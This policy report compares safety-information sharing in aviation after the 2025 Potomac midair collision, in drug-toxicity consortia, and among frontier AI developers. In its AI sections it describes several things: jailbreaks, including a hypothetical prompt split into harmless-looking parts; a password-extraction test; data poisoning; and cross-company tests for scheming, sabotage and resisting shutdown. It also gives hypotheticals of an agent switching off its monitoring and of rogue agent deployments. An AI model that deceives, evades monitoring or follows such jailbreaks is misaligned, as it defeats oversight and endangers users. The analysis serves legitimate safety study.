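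The ASIAS study of terrain warnings is the clearest case of pooled recordings leading to a change. It began with reports from northern California, and analysts then used the findings to look for the same problem elsewhere. According to the FAA, pilots reported fewer false alarms after CAST adopted remedies. The FAA gives no figures, and fewer false alarms are only indirect evidence of fewer crashes. But no single airline could easily have shown that the problem extended across the country.

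CAST has come to rely more on ASIAS over time. A 2013 audit by the Department of Transportation (DOT) Office of Inspector General, *FAA’s Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress*, found that only five of CAST's 76 safety measures had resulted from confidential ASIAS data. By 2018 CAST had adopted more than 100 measures, and the FAA said that the most recent 22 had resulted from ASIAS data.

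### The collision of 29 January 2025

At about 8:48 pm, a PSA Airlines regional jet operating for American Airlines was about to land at Reagan National Airport, beside the Potomac River in Washington. Half a mile from the airport, it collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter that was flying along the river. All 64 people on the jet and the three in the helicopter died.

The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) names several causes, starting with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to the approach to runway 33. The route followed the river's east bank, with a ceiling of 200 feet. A helicopter at that height over the bank would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal descent to the runway, and closer if it strayed over the water. The Black Hawk's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, an error larger than the 75-foot gap.

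Controllers relied on helicopter pilots to see the airliners and keep clear of them. That night the Black Hawk's instructor pilot said he had the jet in sight, but he had probably seen the lights of a different aircraft. The NTSB also lists "the absence of effective data sharing and analysis" among the accident's contributing factors.

### What the records had shown

An airliner's collision-avoidance system first sounds a traffic warning. If the danger grows, it gives an avoidance alert, which instructs the crew to climb or descend. Flight recordings and ground receivers can capture these alerts, and radar shows how close aircraft came. After the crash, the NTSB collected these records along with the written reports of pilots and controllers:

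| Record for the area around the airport | Period | Events | Average | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' ASAP reports of close calls with helicopters | Feb 2020 – Oct 2024 | 85 | 18 a year | Airlines, ASIAS |
| Controllers' mandatory reports of the same | Mar 2013 – Mar 2024 | 90 | 8 a year | FAA air traffic staff, ASIAS |
| Traffic warnings caused by helicopters, from flight recordings | 2021 – 2024 | 5,328 | 111 a month | Airlines, ASIAS |
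| Avoidance alerts caused by helicopters, from flight recordings | 2021 – 2024 | 78 | 1.6 a month | Airlines, ASIAS |
| Avoidance alerts caused by any aircraft, from ground receivers | Apr 2023 – Mar 2025 | 366 | 15 a month | FAA air traffic staff, ASIAS |
| Airliner and helicopter within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet of height, from radar | Oct 2021 – Dec 2024 | 15,214 | 390 a month | FAA air traffic staff, ASIAS |

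Some of these numbers are less alarming than they look. The 15 avoidance alerts a month include those that other airliners set off. Researchers could confidently identify the other aircraft in 123 of the 366 cases, and it was a helicopter in 56 of those 123. The 390 close approaches a month were 1.6% of airline flights at the airport. In many of them, a helicopter pilot may have been watching the jet and keeping clear, as the procedure required. The 85 pilot reports were about one in 190 of the 16,116 reports about the airport.

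Other records were direct evidence of the danger. In the 13 months to January 2025, 260 of the 523 helicopter flights on the stretch of the route where the aircraft collided went above the ceiling at some point. The FAA had the radar data needed to discover this but had not used them to look for it. In April 2024, a pilot reported to NASA that he or she had passed about 300 feet above a helicopter that controllers had never mentioned, and suggested keeping helicopters and airplanes further apart.

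### Without a definition, nobody could compare airports

The FAA defines a "near midair collision" as an event in which aircraft come within 500 feet of each other or a pilot reports a danger of collision. The second criterion depends on the pilot's judgement, and a pilot who never saw the other aircraft cannot report the danger. The agency had no standard measure of closeness for comparing airports or tracking one over time.

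The choice of measure makes an enormous difference. These are the NTSB's counts for airliners and helicopters near the airport over the same 39 months:

| Horizontal distance under | Vertical distance under | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nautical mile (about 6,076 feet) | 400 feet | 15,214 |
| 600 feet | 400 feet | 210 |
| 1,500 feet | 200 feet | 85 |

The first definition yields nearly 180 times as many events as the last. Any of the three could be useful if the FAA applied it everywhere, because analysts could then see whether Washington was unusual.

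One measure that the FAA could compare understated the danger. Airliners near the airport received 13.9 avoidance alerts per 10,000 flights, below the national average of 21.7, and the airport ranked only 114th of 257. These figures are the best argument that the danger was hard to recognise before the crash. But the system gives no avoidance alerts below 900 feet, and jets about to land are already below that height when they pass over the helicopters. ASIAS had identified some risk near two bridges further from the airport, where the alerts still worked. The traffic warnings continue at lower heights, but about half of the airliners using the airport did not record them.

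### Why nobody acted on the warnings

Only ASIAS had access to every warning in the table. It did not actively monitor the radar distances or the alerts from ground receivers. Members could ask for an analysis of a particular hazard, but an airline that had not recognised the danger had no reason to ask.

PSA belonged to ASIAS and reviewed ASIAS's results every month, although these were three to six months old. PSA did not have the radar measurements of distance. It considered the airport one of its most complex, but mainly because of mistakes on the ground, such as aircraft entering a runway without permission. The pilots' union did not know of a heightened collision risk there either.

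The Army did not take part in ASIAS or ask the FAA for data, even though military aircraft made 79% of the helicopter flights on the routes near the airport. It also had no programme for analysing its helicopters' flight recordings. Defence Department policy required one, but an Army official testified that the department had not paid for it. The brigade's pilots had submitted no hazard reports in the previous year. They may not have known there was anything to report, because a helicopter can trigger an alert in a jet without its own crew finding out. Another helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had been triggering alerts.

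The FAA's air traffic organisation had the most data and the authority to move the route. It used software, which MITRE had helped develop, to pick out risky encounters from radar data. Between June 2022 and May 2025 the software flagged 874 encounters in the area, but the reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. They had concentrated on whether anyone had broken a rule, which was the wrong test in a place where the rules allowed jets and helicopters to pass so close together.

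Some controllers had recognised the danger without any pooled data. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in almost the same place as the 2025 collision. The tower's controllers formed a working group with helicopter operators. The group proposed moving or abolishing that part of the helicopter route, and later proposed marking the most dangerous spots on pilots' charts. The FAA rejected the markings because its chart rules allowed "hotspots" only for places on the ground. Members of the group recalled hearing little about why the route stayed where it was.

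The controllers' experience resembles what happened before TWA Flight 514, when United's warning about the Dulles approach apparently got no further than the tower. An airline that turns down a recommendation from its ASAP committee must record the reason. A similar rule for the FAA would have required a manager to explain in writing why a known collision risk was acceptable. Fear may also have weakened the warnings. A former safety specialist at the tower told investigators that managers discouraged reports because they made the tower "look bad", and that she suffered retaliation for raising concerns.

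Pooling data can still be useful despite these failures. In the weeks after the crash, ASIAS supplied counts of close encounters, and analysts soon found where and when most of them occurred. Analysts could have used the data to find this years earlier if someone with the power to change the route had asked.

### What the auditors had already found

DOT's inspector general had reported related weaknesses in 2013. Although 44 airlines had joined ASIAS, only 24 were supplying flight recordings, which covered about 41% of airline flights. One airline captured only 60 to 75% of its monthly data because it had too few mechanics to download the rest.

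The auditors also warned that ASIAS had little information from outside the airlines. Only a few other operators were sending it data, including two corporate operators and two flight schools. FAA officials agreed that this mattered because airlines and other operators share the same airspace. The audit gave the example of airliners around New York crossing the paths of helicopters from Manhattan. By 2024 ASIAS had 15 helicopter organisations among its members, but not the one most relevant to the Washington collision.

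In the 2013 audit, 74% of the FAA inspectors and analysts who knew about ASIAS thought that access to its national trends would help them oversee airlines. The FAA had promised this access by 2010 and then postponed it to 2015. By the time of a second audit, by the DOT Office of Inspector General (2021), inspectors were still waiting for access, and the FAA had no robust process for prioritizing requests for analysis.

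Both audits also tracked the FAA's plan to use ASIAS to predict accidents. In 2013 the agency planned to have software by 2014 that would detect trends in problems such as aircraft flying too close together, and to complete the main predictive tools by 2018. As of 2021, it expected to finish integrating those tools in 2025.

Fixing everything on the auditors' list might not have prevented the collision. The auditors wanted to help inspectors who oversee airlines, but the hazard lay in a helicopter route and the way controllers used it. The lack of a system for setting priorities is more relevant, and so are the missing operators, since an exchange with data from 99% of airline flights can still miss a danger posed by aircraft outside it.

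### What the FAA has done since

On 11 March 2025 the NTSB urged the FAA to close the stretch of the route beside the airport whenever jets were using the runway. Three days later the FAA removed that stretch from its charts altogether, which the NTSB said went beyond what it had asked. The FAA has since analysed helicopter routes elsewhere using objective measures of distance. In December 2025 it announced a single safety management system for the whole agency, partly to make sure it acts quickly on near misses.

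The NTSB's final report made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. Several concern data:

- The FAA should define a close encounter objectively and publish a database showing where such encounters happen.
- It should promptly tell everyone involved in a near collision or an avoidance alert, while the records still exist.
- The Army should monitor flight data from its helicopters and find out why its pilots seldom file reports.
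- DOT's inspector general should audit how every FAA air traffic control facility shares data with the operators around it.

The first recommendation would partly restore public information about near midair collisions. The FAA used to publish a database of them but stopped adding to it in 2021, when it changed software. It could publish distances measured by radar without breaking its promises to the airlines, because the measurements don't come from the airlines' confidential records. Confidentiality restricted even the crash investigation. Under a 2012 agreement, the NTSB needed the ASIAS board's approval to obtain data and to publish anything from it, and investigators received only summaries of the pilots' reports.

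In September 2026 the board called 11 of the FAA's 33 answers to its safety recommendations unacceptable, according to Shepardson (2026), in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*. The FAA had not agreed to require ADS-B In, equipment that receives other aircraft's positions and shows them in the cockpit. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said ADS-B In could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. The FAA had told the board in November 2024 that its existing rules on this technology were adequate, but at the hearing after the crash a senior FAA official supported requiring the equipment in busy airspace.

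Congress could impose the requirement itself, but the House and Senate had produced competing bills. In July the NTSB pressed them to agree on one (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*). In November the National Academies warned that the airport still had safety risks and called for stronger oversight and a full assessment of how much traffic it can handle (Ryan, 2026, *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*).

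## What frontier AI developers exchange today

In March 2025, six AI companies signed an agreement to share information about dangers in their most capable models. They share it through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry-supported non-profit. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models and published the results. The two companies and Google are planning a body to set common safety standards.

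### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The FMF's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes about a year of work with the members' experts and lawyers to settle what the companies could share and to arrange legal protection. FMF staff also tried simply alerting researchers to published work. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, the staff told researchers at other companies who worked on the same problem. They did the same with OpenAI's threat reports.

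The agreement is voluntary and covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that weaken a model's safety or security. They include jailbreaks and "data poisoning", in which someone plants harmful material in the data a model learns from.
- **Threats** are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. Members can share who may be behind an attack, how it works and what technical traces it leaves.
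- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, or acting without human control.

Most everyday failures, such as a chatbot's bad medical advice, fall outside these categories. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) chose this narrow scope deliberately. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that a short list of categories brings together the teams who can fix a problem and spares them many reports they cannot use.

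In a hypothetical exchange, a tester at one company finds that a model will answer a prohibited question about a virus if the user splits it into ten harmless-looking parts. The company sends the ten prompts to the other members through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). Each member tries the prompts on its own models, and if a model fails, its developer can train it to recognise the pattern. The recipients don't need to know which model failed first or when its developer plans to release the next one.

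### What members may do with the information

The agreement allows nine uses. Members may use what they receive to detect threats, find weaknesses in their own systems, improve safeguards and monitoring, design safety tests, and prepare for incidents. They may also use it in safety research, in their internal safety policies, and in safety-related parts of model development, such as generating artificial training examples to correct a known fault.

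These limits are sensible but hard to enforce. Suppose a company explains how its model became unusually good at finding flaws in software. A researcher at another company may read the explanation to design a safety test, but she cannot forget it when she returns to improving her own company's model. ASIAS avoids this problem because airlines never see one another's records. The FMF cannot do the same with jailbreaks, because a company has to see a jailbreak to defend against it.

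The Frontier Model Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and keep the exchange within antitrust law, but it has not published the terms. Outsiders therefore do not know whether it removes the sender's name or keeps a copy of what members send, or what would happen to a company that used a competitor's information to improve a product.

### What the exchange has achieved so far

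In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) reported on the first year of its information exchange in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. Members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and had used them to make their models safer. The FMF had also used the exchange to write guidance and build test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about biology or computer security that either a scientist or an attacker might ask. In May, the FMF said the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

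These statements are plausible, since a company that receives a working jailbreak has a strong reason to block it. But the FMF has published neither the agreement nor any figures. It has not said how many items members have shared, whether all six have contributed, or how quickly recipients fixed the flaws. It has good reason to keep the jailbreaks secret, because criminals could use them, but publishing a count would help criminals very little.

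Several important developers are outside the exchange, including the Canadian company Cohere, Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, and SpaceX, which owns Grok's developer, xAI. In February the FMF said it would pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. It also planned to create new channels with governments, more widely distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish, and make its methods compatible with other reporting systems.

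Little of this was visible by September. In May the Frontier Model Forum had promised further updates on the exchange "over the coming months", but its *Publications* list included none in September. The list had new guidance on AI agents, biological tools and tests in several languages, but no new participants. The pilot may have gone ahead quietly, since a company might not want to advertise that it was receiving other companies' jailbreaks.

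Legal uncertainty may explain part of the delay. In June, Chris Meserole, who directs the FMF, asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when the government might have to release information that companies had volunteered (full testimony in Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*). Airlines had the same worry about releasing FOQA data, and Congress eventually passed a law to address it. Many developers already have their own voluntary channels with the government, including with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models.

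### Sharing information about companies that copy models

The best-documented use of the exchange also has the clearest commercial motive. In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the FMF to detect "adversarial distillation".

In distillation, a developer sends a powerful "teacher" model a very large number of questions and trains a "student" model to produce similar answers. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) described one form of distillation by outsiders as largely accepted if they are not trying to build a commercial competitor. Distillation becomes "adversarial" when someone does it on a large scale in breach of the teacher model's terms of service.

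Sharing information could help because a copier can spread its questions among several companies. Suppose each company investigates any group of accounts that sends more than 100,000 similar questions a month. A copier that sends 90,000 to each of three companies will avoid investigation despite sending 270,000 in total. If the companies compare payment details or network addresses, they may discover that they share a customer.

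The Frontier Model Forum presents adversarial distillation as a safety problem. Its *Adversarial Distillation* explains that a copy can acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole told Congress that if the copier releases its model openly, anyone can use it for attacks with no safeguards to stop them. He thought efforts to secure US infrastructure would fail unless the country also dealt with adversarial distillation.

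This is a real danger when the student model learns to break into computer networks or design a pathogen. The danger depends on which abilities the student acquires and how its developer releases it, but the terms of service forbid all copying. A company that copied only a model's skill at writing advertisements would threaten the original developer's revenue but pose little risk to safety. A company that added excellent safeguards to its copy would still violate the terms. The companies could more credibly claim to be protecting safety if they limited this exchange to attempts to copy dangerous abilities.

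The exchange therefore probably protects both safety and commercial position, and the commercial interest alone would be enough to explain it. Members also give up little by taking part, because a company that reports a copier is exposing someone else's misconduct, whereas a pilot who files an ASAP report is admitting a mistake. The April exchange shows that competitors can work together quickly against an outsider, but it is weak evidence that they will tell one another about their own failures.

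### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic were more open about each other's weaknesses in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. They published their findings on the same day in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025), and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

All of these models were already on the market. OpenAI used Claude through the same interface as paying customers, so it could study the models' answers but not how Anthropic had trained them. Both companies switched off some external safeguards that would have blocked the test questions, as testers commonly do when they want to know how a model itself behaves.

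In one of OpenAI's tests, researchers hid a password in a model's instructions and tried to trick the model into revealing it. One prompt asked for a poem whose first letters would spell out the password. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly. On a harder version, the Claude models did as well as OpenAI's or slightly better. In one odd failure, Opus 4 recognised a trick but revealed the password while explaining why it should not fall for it.

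The other results were mixed:

- **Conflicting instructions.** When a user tried to talk a model out of its developer's rules, the Claude models held out best, slightly ahead of o3.
- **Jailbreaks.** The Claude models resisted less well than o3 and o4-mini.
- **Invented facts.** The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, and often got the rest wrong. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more. The models could not look anything up online.
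- **Scheming.** In tests of whether a model would deceive people or secretly pursue its own aims, o3 and Sonnet 4 did so least often.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in simulated situations where they could assist with misuse, flatter a user who was wrong, sabotage work or resist being shut down. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models appeared seriously misaligned, meaning that none consistently pursued aims its developer had not intended. OpenAI's o3 behaved best. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely to help with misuse, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

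These scores are a poor basis for ranking the companies, as OpenAI acknowledged. Its staff wrote the prompts for the conflicting-instructions test by looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, then gave Claude the same prompts. That gave Claude an advantage, because nobody had searched for its weaknesses. In one of the jailbreak tests, the grading software made mistakes, and after the researchers allowed for these, Claude did about as well as o3. The kidney consortium had a similar problem when a second pathologist graded the slides differently. The tests were also deliberately difficult, so they do not show how often the models misbehave in ordinary use.

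It is less clear how much the companies learned. OpenAI said that Anthropic's results largely confirmed its own findings and research priorities, though it valued some unusual scenarios it had not focused on, such as whether a model would act as a whistleblower. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run but wanted more standard tools for next time. Anthropic later released a tool that may help, Petri, which its *Alignment Science Blog* describes as free software that uses AI agents to create test situations for other models.

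The main limitation was that the findings about OpenAI's older models came too late to affect their release. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when it published the results. Testing before release would be more useful, but it would reveal an unreleased model to a competitor. Even so, the exercise produced better public evidence than the FMF's first year did, because readers could see the scores, examples of failures and many of the tests' weaknesses.

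### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The organisation would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves.

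The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch a new body by early 2027, without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gives its tentative name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The body would write rules for how developers test new models and report incidents, and would decide which outside auditors are qualified. Nobody has explained how it would enforce the rules. The companies do not appear to have launched it by early December.

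Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary by 李 of The Information's report, adds that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The companies had still not decided who could join, or whether the body would run tests itself or leave them to CAISI. They did not expect the body to cover Meta or most open-source developers at first, but it could do so later if those developers' models became capable enough.

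Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the largest American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere competes with them, but his concern about who writes the rules is reasonable, because a standard that required every developer to pay for months of testing would be a minor expense for Google and might put a small company out of business.

If the new body goes ahead, common rules for reporting incidents would fill a gap, since the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has published only broad categories. But companies may not report many of their mistakes to a body that judges whether they meet its standards. Pilots reported in large numbers to NASA but not to the FAA, which could punish them. The FMF has kept the two roles separate. In slides with the same title as its May paper, it told a government workshop that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. The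 paper warns that companies will share less if doing so could trigger a legal duty to report.

### Pledges to governments

Companies have also made promises to governments, but few of these concern sharing. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan focused on internal controls and independent audits.

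The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five steps the companies have now agreed to take. By 31 December each will form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. None of the steps involves sharing information with another developer. An auditor may well discover a danger relevant to other companies, but the steps do not require it to warn them. The commitments remain voluntary, and LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed a deadline.

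The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security comes closer to an exchange. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). But the call sets no deadlines. Google and Meta did not sign it, though they could still receive a warning through the FMF if the company sharing it also chose to send it there.

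In early December several developers also signed the Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse describes ten principles on matters such as honesty, human control and protecting the environment. It is unclear whether the principles are binding.

### How the FMF differs from the older exchanges

The FMF's exchange is much younger than the other two in the table and, unsurprisingly, has produced less. It also works differently.

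| | FMF | ASIAS | Kidney biomarker consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Six AI companies | More than 220 aircraft operators | 18 companies in 2015 |
| Custodian | The FMF runs the channel, but has not said what it stores | MITRE, whose role may be changing | C-Path coordinates the work |
| Data shared | Vulnerabilities, threats, dangerous capabilities | Flight recordings, crew reports, radar and weather | Results of animal studies, mostly on well-known poisons |
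| Permitted use | Nine safety and security uses | Safety only | Testing biomarkers and seeking their qualification |
| Format | Three broad categories, with no published common form | One definition applied to many airlines' recordings | Agreed terms and a damage scale from 0 to 5 |
| Regulator's role | None in the exchange itself | The FAA pays, helps to govern and can act on findings | The FDA helped to pay, ran experiments and judged the evidence |
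| Output | Shared jailbreaks, guidance and test datasets | Benchmarks, studies and remedies | Seven tests for rats and one score for people |
| Public evidence | General statements by the FMF | Government audits and some findings | Detailed reviews by two regulators |

Much of the difference comes from what the members share. ASIAS needs data from thousands of flights to show that approaches at one airport are unusually steep, and the kidney consortium needed hundreds of rats to show that a protein was a reliable sign of injury. A report of a single jailbreak is useful as soon as another company learns of it. Such reports within the FMF resemble United's notice about the approach to Dulles, except that they also reach competitors. Six members are enough for this kind of exchange, but they would need far more data, in a common format, to find out whether jailbreaks are becoming more frequent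 or which safeguards work best.

A regulator is less necessary for fixing a jailbreak than it was for moving the helicopter route in Washington, because only the FAA could move the route, while each AI company can repair its own model. But nobody outside the company can check that it has made the repair. The kidney consortium also benefited from having to persuade the FDA's reviewers, who challenged its evidence. No one with similar authority has asked the FMF's members to support their claims.

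An airline must keep supplying at least one type of data to stay in ASIAS. The FMF describes its exchange as voluntary and has not said whether members must contribute anything. If a company's agent broke out of a test environment, the FMF agreement would probably allow the company to tell the other members, since it covers models that act autonomously. The company could also say nothing and still receive the other members' warnings.

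ASIAS also discloses little, but government auditors have examined it and reported that many of its airlines were not supplying flight recordings. By contrast, nobody outside the FMF's exchange would know if two of its six members were supplying nearly all the warnings.

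## Where the comparison with drugs and aviation breaks down

The Frontier Model Forum recommends that AI companies draw on the experience of aviation and nuclear power when they decide how to exchange safety information. But *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments could regulate AI models in use, compares AI with finance, drugs and aviation and finds only partial lessons in each. AI developers differ from drug makers and airlines in at least seven ways that affect how they can share safety information.

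### A safety result can reveal how strong a model is

A drug maker that shares a better kidney test reveals nothing about the drugs it is developing. But if an AI developer reports that its next model can break into a well-defended computer network, competitors learn how strong that model is.

Self-driving car companies already have a similar problem. They resemble AI developers more than airlines do, because they train their own models. Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed 12 people who worked with these companies' records of crashes and near-crashes for *My Precious Crash Data* (2025). The records were expensive to prepare and contained clues to how a company built its machine-learning models. The employees regarded safety knowledge as a private advantage over competitors, and their companies rarely shared more than regulators required. With only 12 interviews, the study can't establish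 how common these views are.

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a paper about governments' AI safety institutes, says that leaked test results could point competitors towards research they would not otherwise have thought promising. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that if a company revealed a large shift of computing power to internal use, competitors might feel they had to speed up their own research, and suggests publishing high-level summaries instead.

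Much of what developers know about safety reveals far less than a test score does:

| Safety information | What a competitor could learn about the sender's models |
|---|---|
| A prompt that defeats the safeguards of models already on sale | Almost nothing |
| How often a monitoring system raises false alarms | Little |
| How a model switched off its monitoring software | Little, without the model's name and scores |
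| An unreleased model's score on a test of hacking ability | Roughly how strong the next product is |
| The technique that produced the highest score | Something worth copying |

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly describes some work on testing for dangerous abilities as an area of mutual interest, but describes methods for bringing out more dangerous abilities as potentially too sensitive to share. Drug makers made a similar distinction when they pooled toxicity records but hid the compounds' structures.

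AI developers have also trusted an outsider with sensitive information. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. METR published this warning about the industry while trying not to invite comparisons between the companies.

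The pilot's terms favoured the companies. Any company could have left without the public finding out, and each could remove or anonymise private information about itself. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its decisions. The pilot is therefore weak evidence that competitors will accept an embarrassing finding, though it is good evidence that they will share confidential information with the same third party.

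### Six companies are easy to tell apart

ASIAS can hide one airline among more than 220 operators, but the Frontier Model Forum has only six members. Suppose the forum passes on this hypothetical warning without naming the sender: "A coding agent switched off its monitoring while working on its developer's own research. The developer has since tightened its rules for internal use." Each recipient can rule itself out, which leaves five companies. It can then check which of them sell coding agents, use agents heavily in research, or have recently announced new rules.

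Assume that each clue fits the sender and has an even chance of fitting any other company. After k clues, the number of companies that still fit is on average:

possible senders = 1 + (members − 2) × (1/2)^k

The formula subtracts two members because the reader has ruled itself out and the sender always fits.

| | 220 operators | Six AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Possible senders before any clue | 219 | 5 |
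| After one clue | 110 | 3 |
| After three clues | 28 | 1.5 |
| Chance that three clues leave only the sender | practically nil | 59% |

With 20 members, the chance would fall to 9%. Admitting more companies would therefore help a great deal, even if the exchange never grew as large as ASIAS.

The members could also identify themselves to each other, as airlines do at the InfoShare meetings, and rely on rules about how each may use the information. This would probably work for jailbreaks, since users have tricked every developer's models. A company that briefly lost control of an agent has more to fear, because a competitor that knows its name could hint at the problem to customers or officials without leaving proof that it broke the rules.

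### What a clean record would prove

Suppose that one developer's agents complete 200,000 tasks without a serious failure. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If each task has the same small chance p of failing, independently of the others, the chance of n tasks in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

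p ≈ 3/n

If a developer records no failures in 200,000 tasks, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 15 in a million, by what statisticians call the rule of three. If five such developers pool their records, they have a million tasks without a failure, and the limit falls to about 3 in a million.

The lower limit applies to every developer only if their systems fail at the same rate. If four of the systems never fail and the fifth fails 1.5 times in 100,000 tasks, the fifth developer should expect three failures in its 200,000 tasks, so it has a 5% chance of seeing none. The pool has the same 5% chance of showing no failures, because the other four systems contribute none. The fifth developer's customers would therefore learn no more about its system from a million clean tasks than from its own 200,000.

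Airlines can more easily apply each other's safety data because most of them fly the same types of aircraft. Each AI developer trains its own models, but these models make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

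Language models share only some of their weaknesses. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models and scored how often each pair made the same mistake, with 0 for chance and 1 for the maximum possible. Pairs that wrote in the most similar ways averaged 0.17, and the least similar pairs averaged 0.09. So even the least similar pairs shared some weaknesses, but most of their mistakes were not shared beyond what chance would produce.

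All three papers measured wrong answers to test questions, which may be a poor guide to how often an agent deceives its developer or deletes a customer's files. The papers give developers a good reason to try one another's jailbreaks, but they do not justify adding up five companies' clean records and presenting the total as proof that each company is safe. Drug researchers face a related danger, because treating patients from different trials as if they came from a single trial can even reverse the apparent link between a drug and a side effect (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*).

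### AI systems change before the evidence builds up

An airliner can stay in service for decades, but a developer may replace its best model within months, so much of its safety record may come from older versions. If only 20,000 of the 200,000 clean tasks used the newest version, the limit for that version is 15 in 100,000, ten times the 1.5 in 100,000 that the company might advertise by counting them all. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) makes a similar objection to borrowing from clinical trials and aviation. It argues that AI capabilities change so quickly that what evaluators need to check before release keeps changing, and that experts disagree more about what to measure in AI than they do about airworthiness.

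*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also points out that, unlike aircraft software, an AI model may acquire abilities that nobody foresaw and can be dangerous while the developer is still building it. A safety-data exchange that covered only products on sale would miss dangers that arise during development.

The categories used to classify AI incidents can become obsolete. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a list of AI methods drawn up before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most incidents would now fall under "other", but revising the list would make old and new records harder to compare. The paper also raises the problem of how to count one flaw that does harm in many places. If 1,000 companies' software uses the same faulty model, a database might record one incident or 1,000.

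Drug makers also have to assess products that differ from earlier ones. The kidney consortium dealt with this by pooling evidence about a test for kidney damage, which companies could then use on compounds that did not exist when the work began. AI developers could likewise share test methods, jailbreaks and descriptions of how safeguards failed, which may stay useful after a model is retired. But they will find it much harder to build a long statistical record like the one airlines have.

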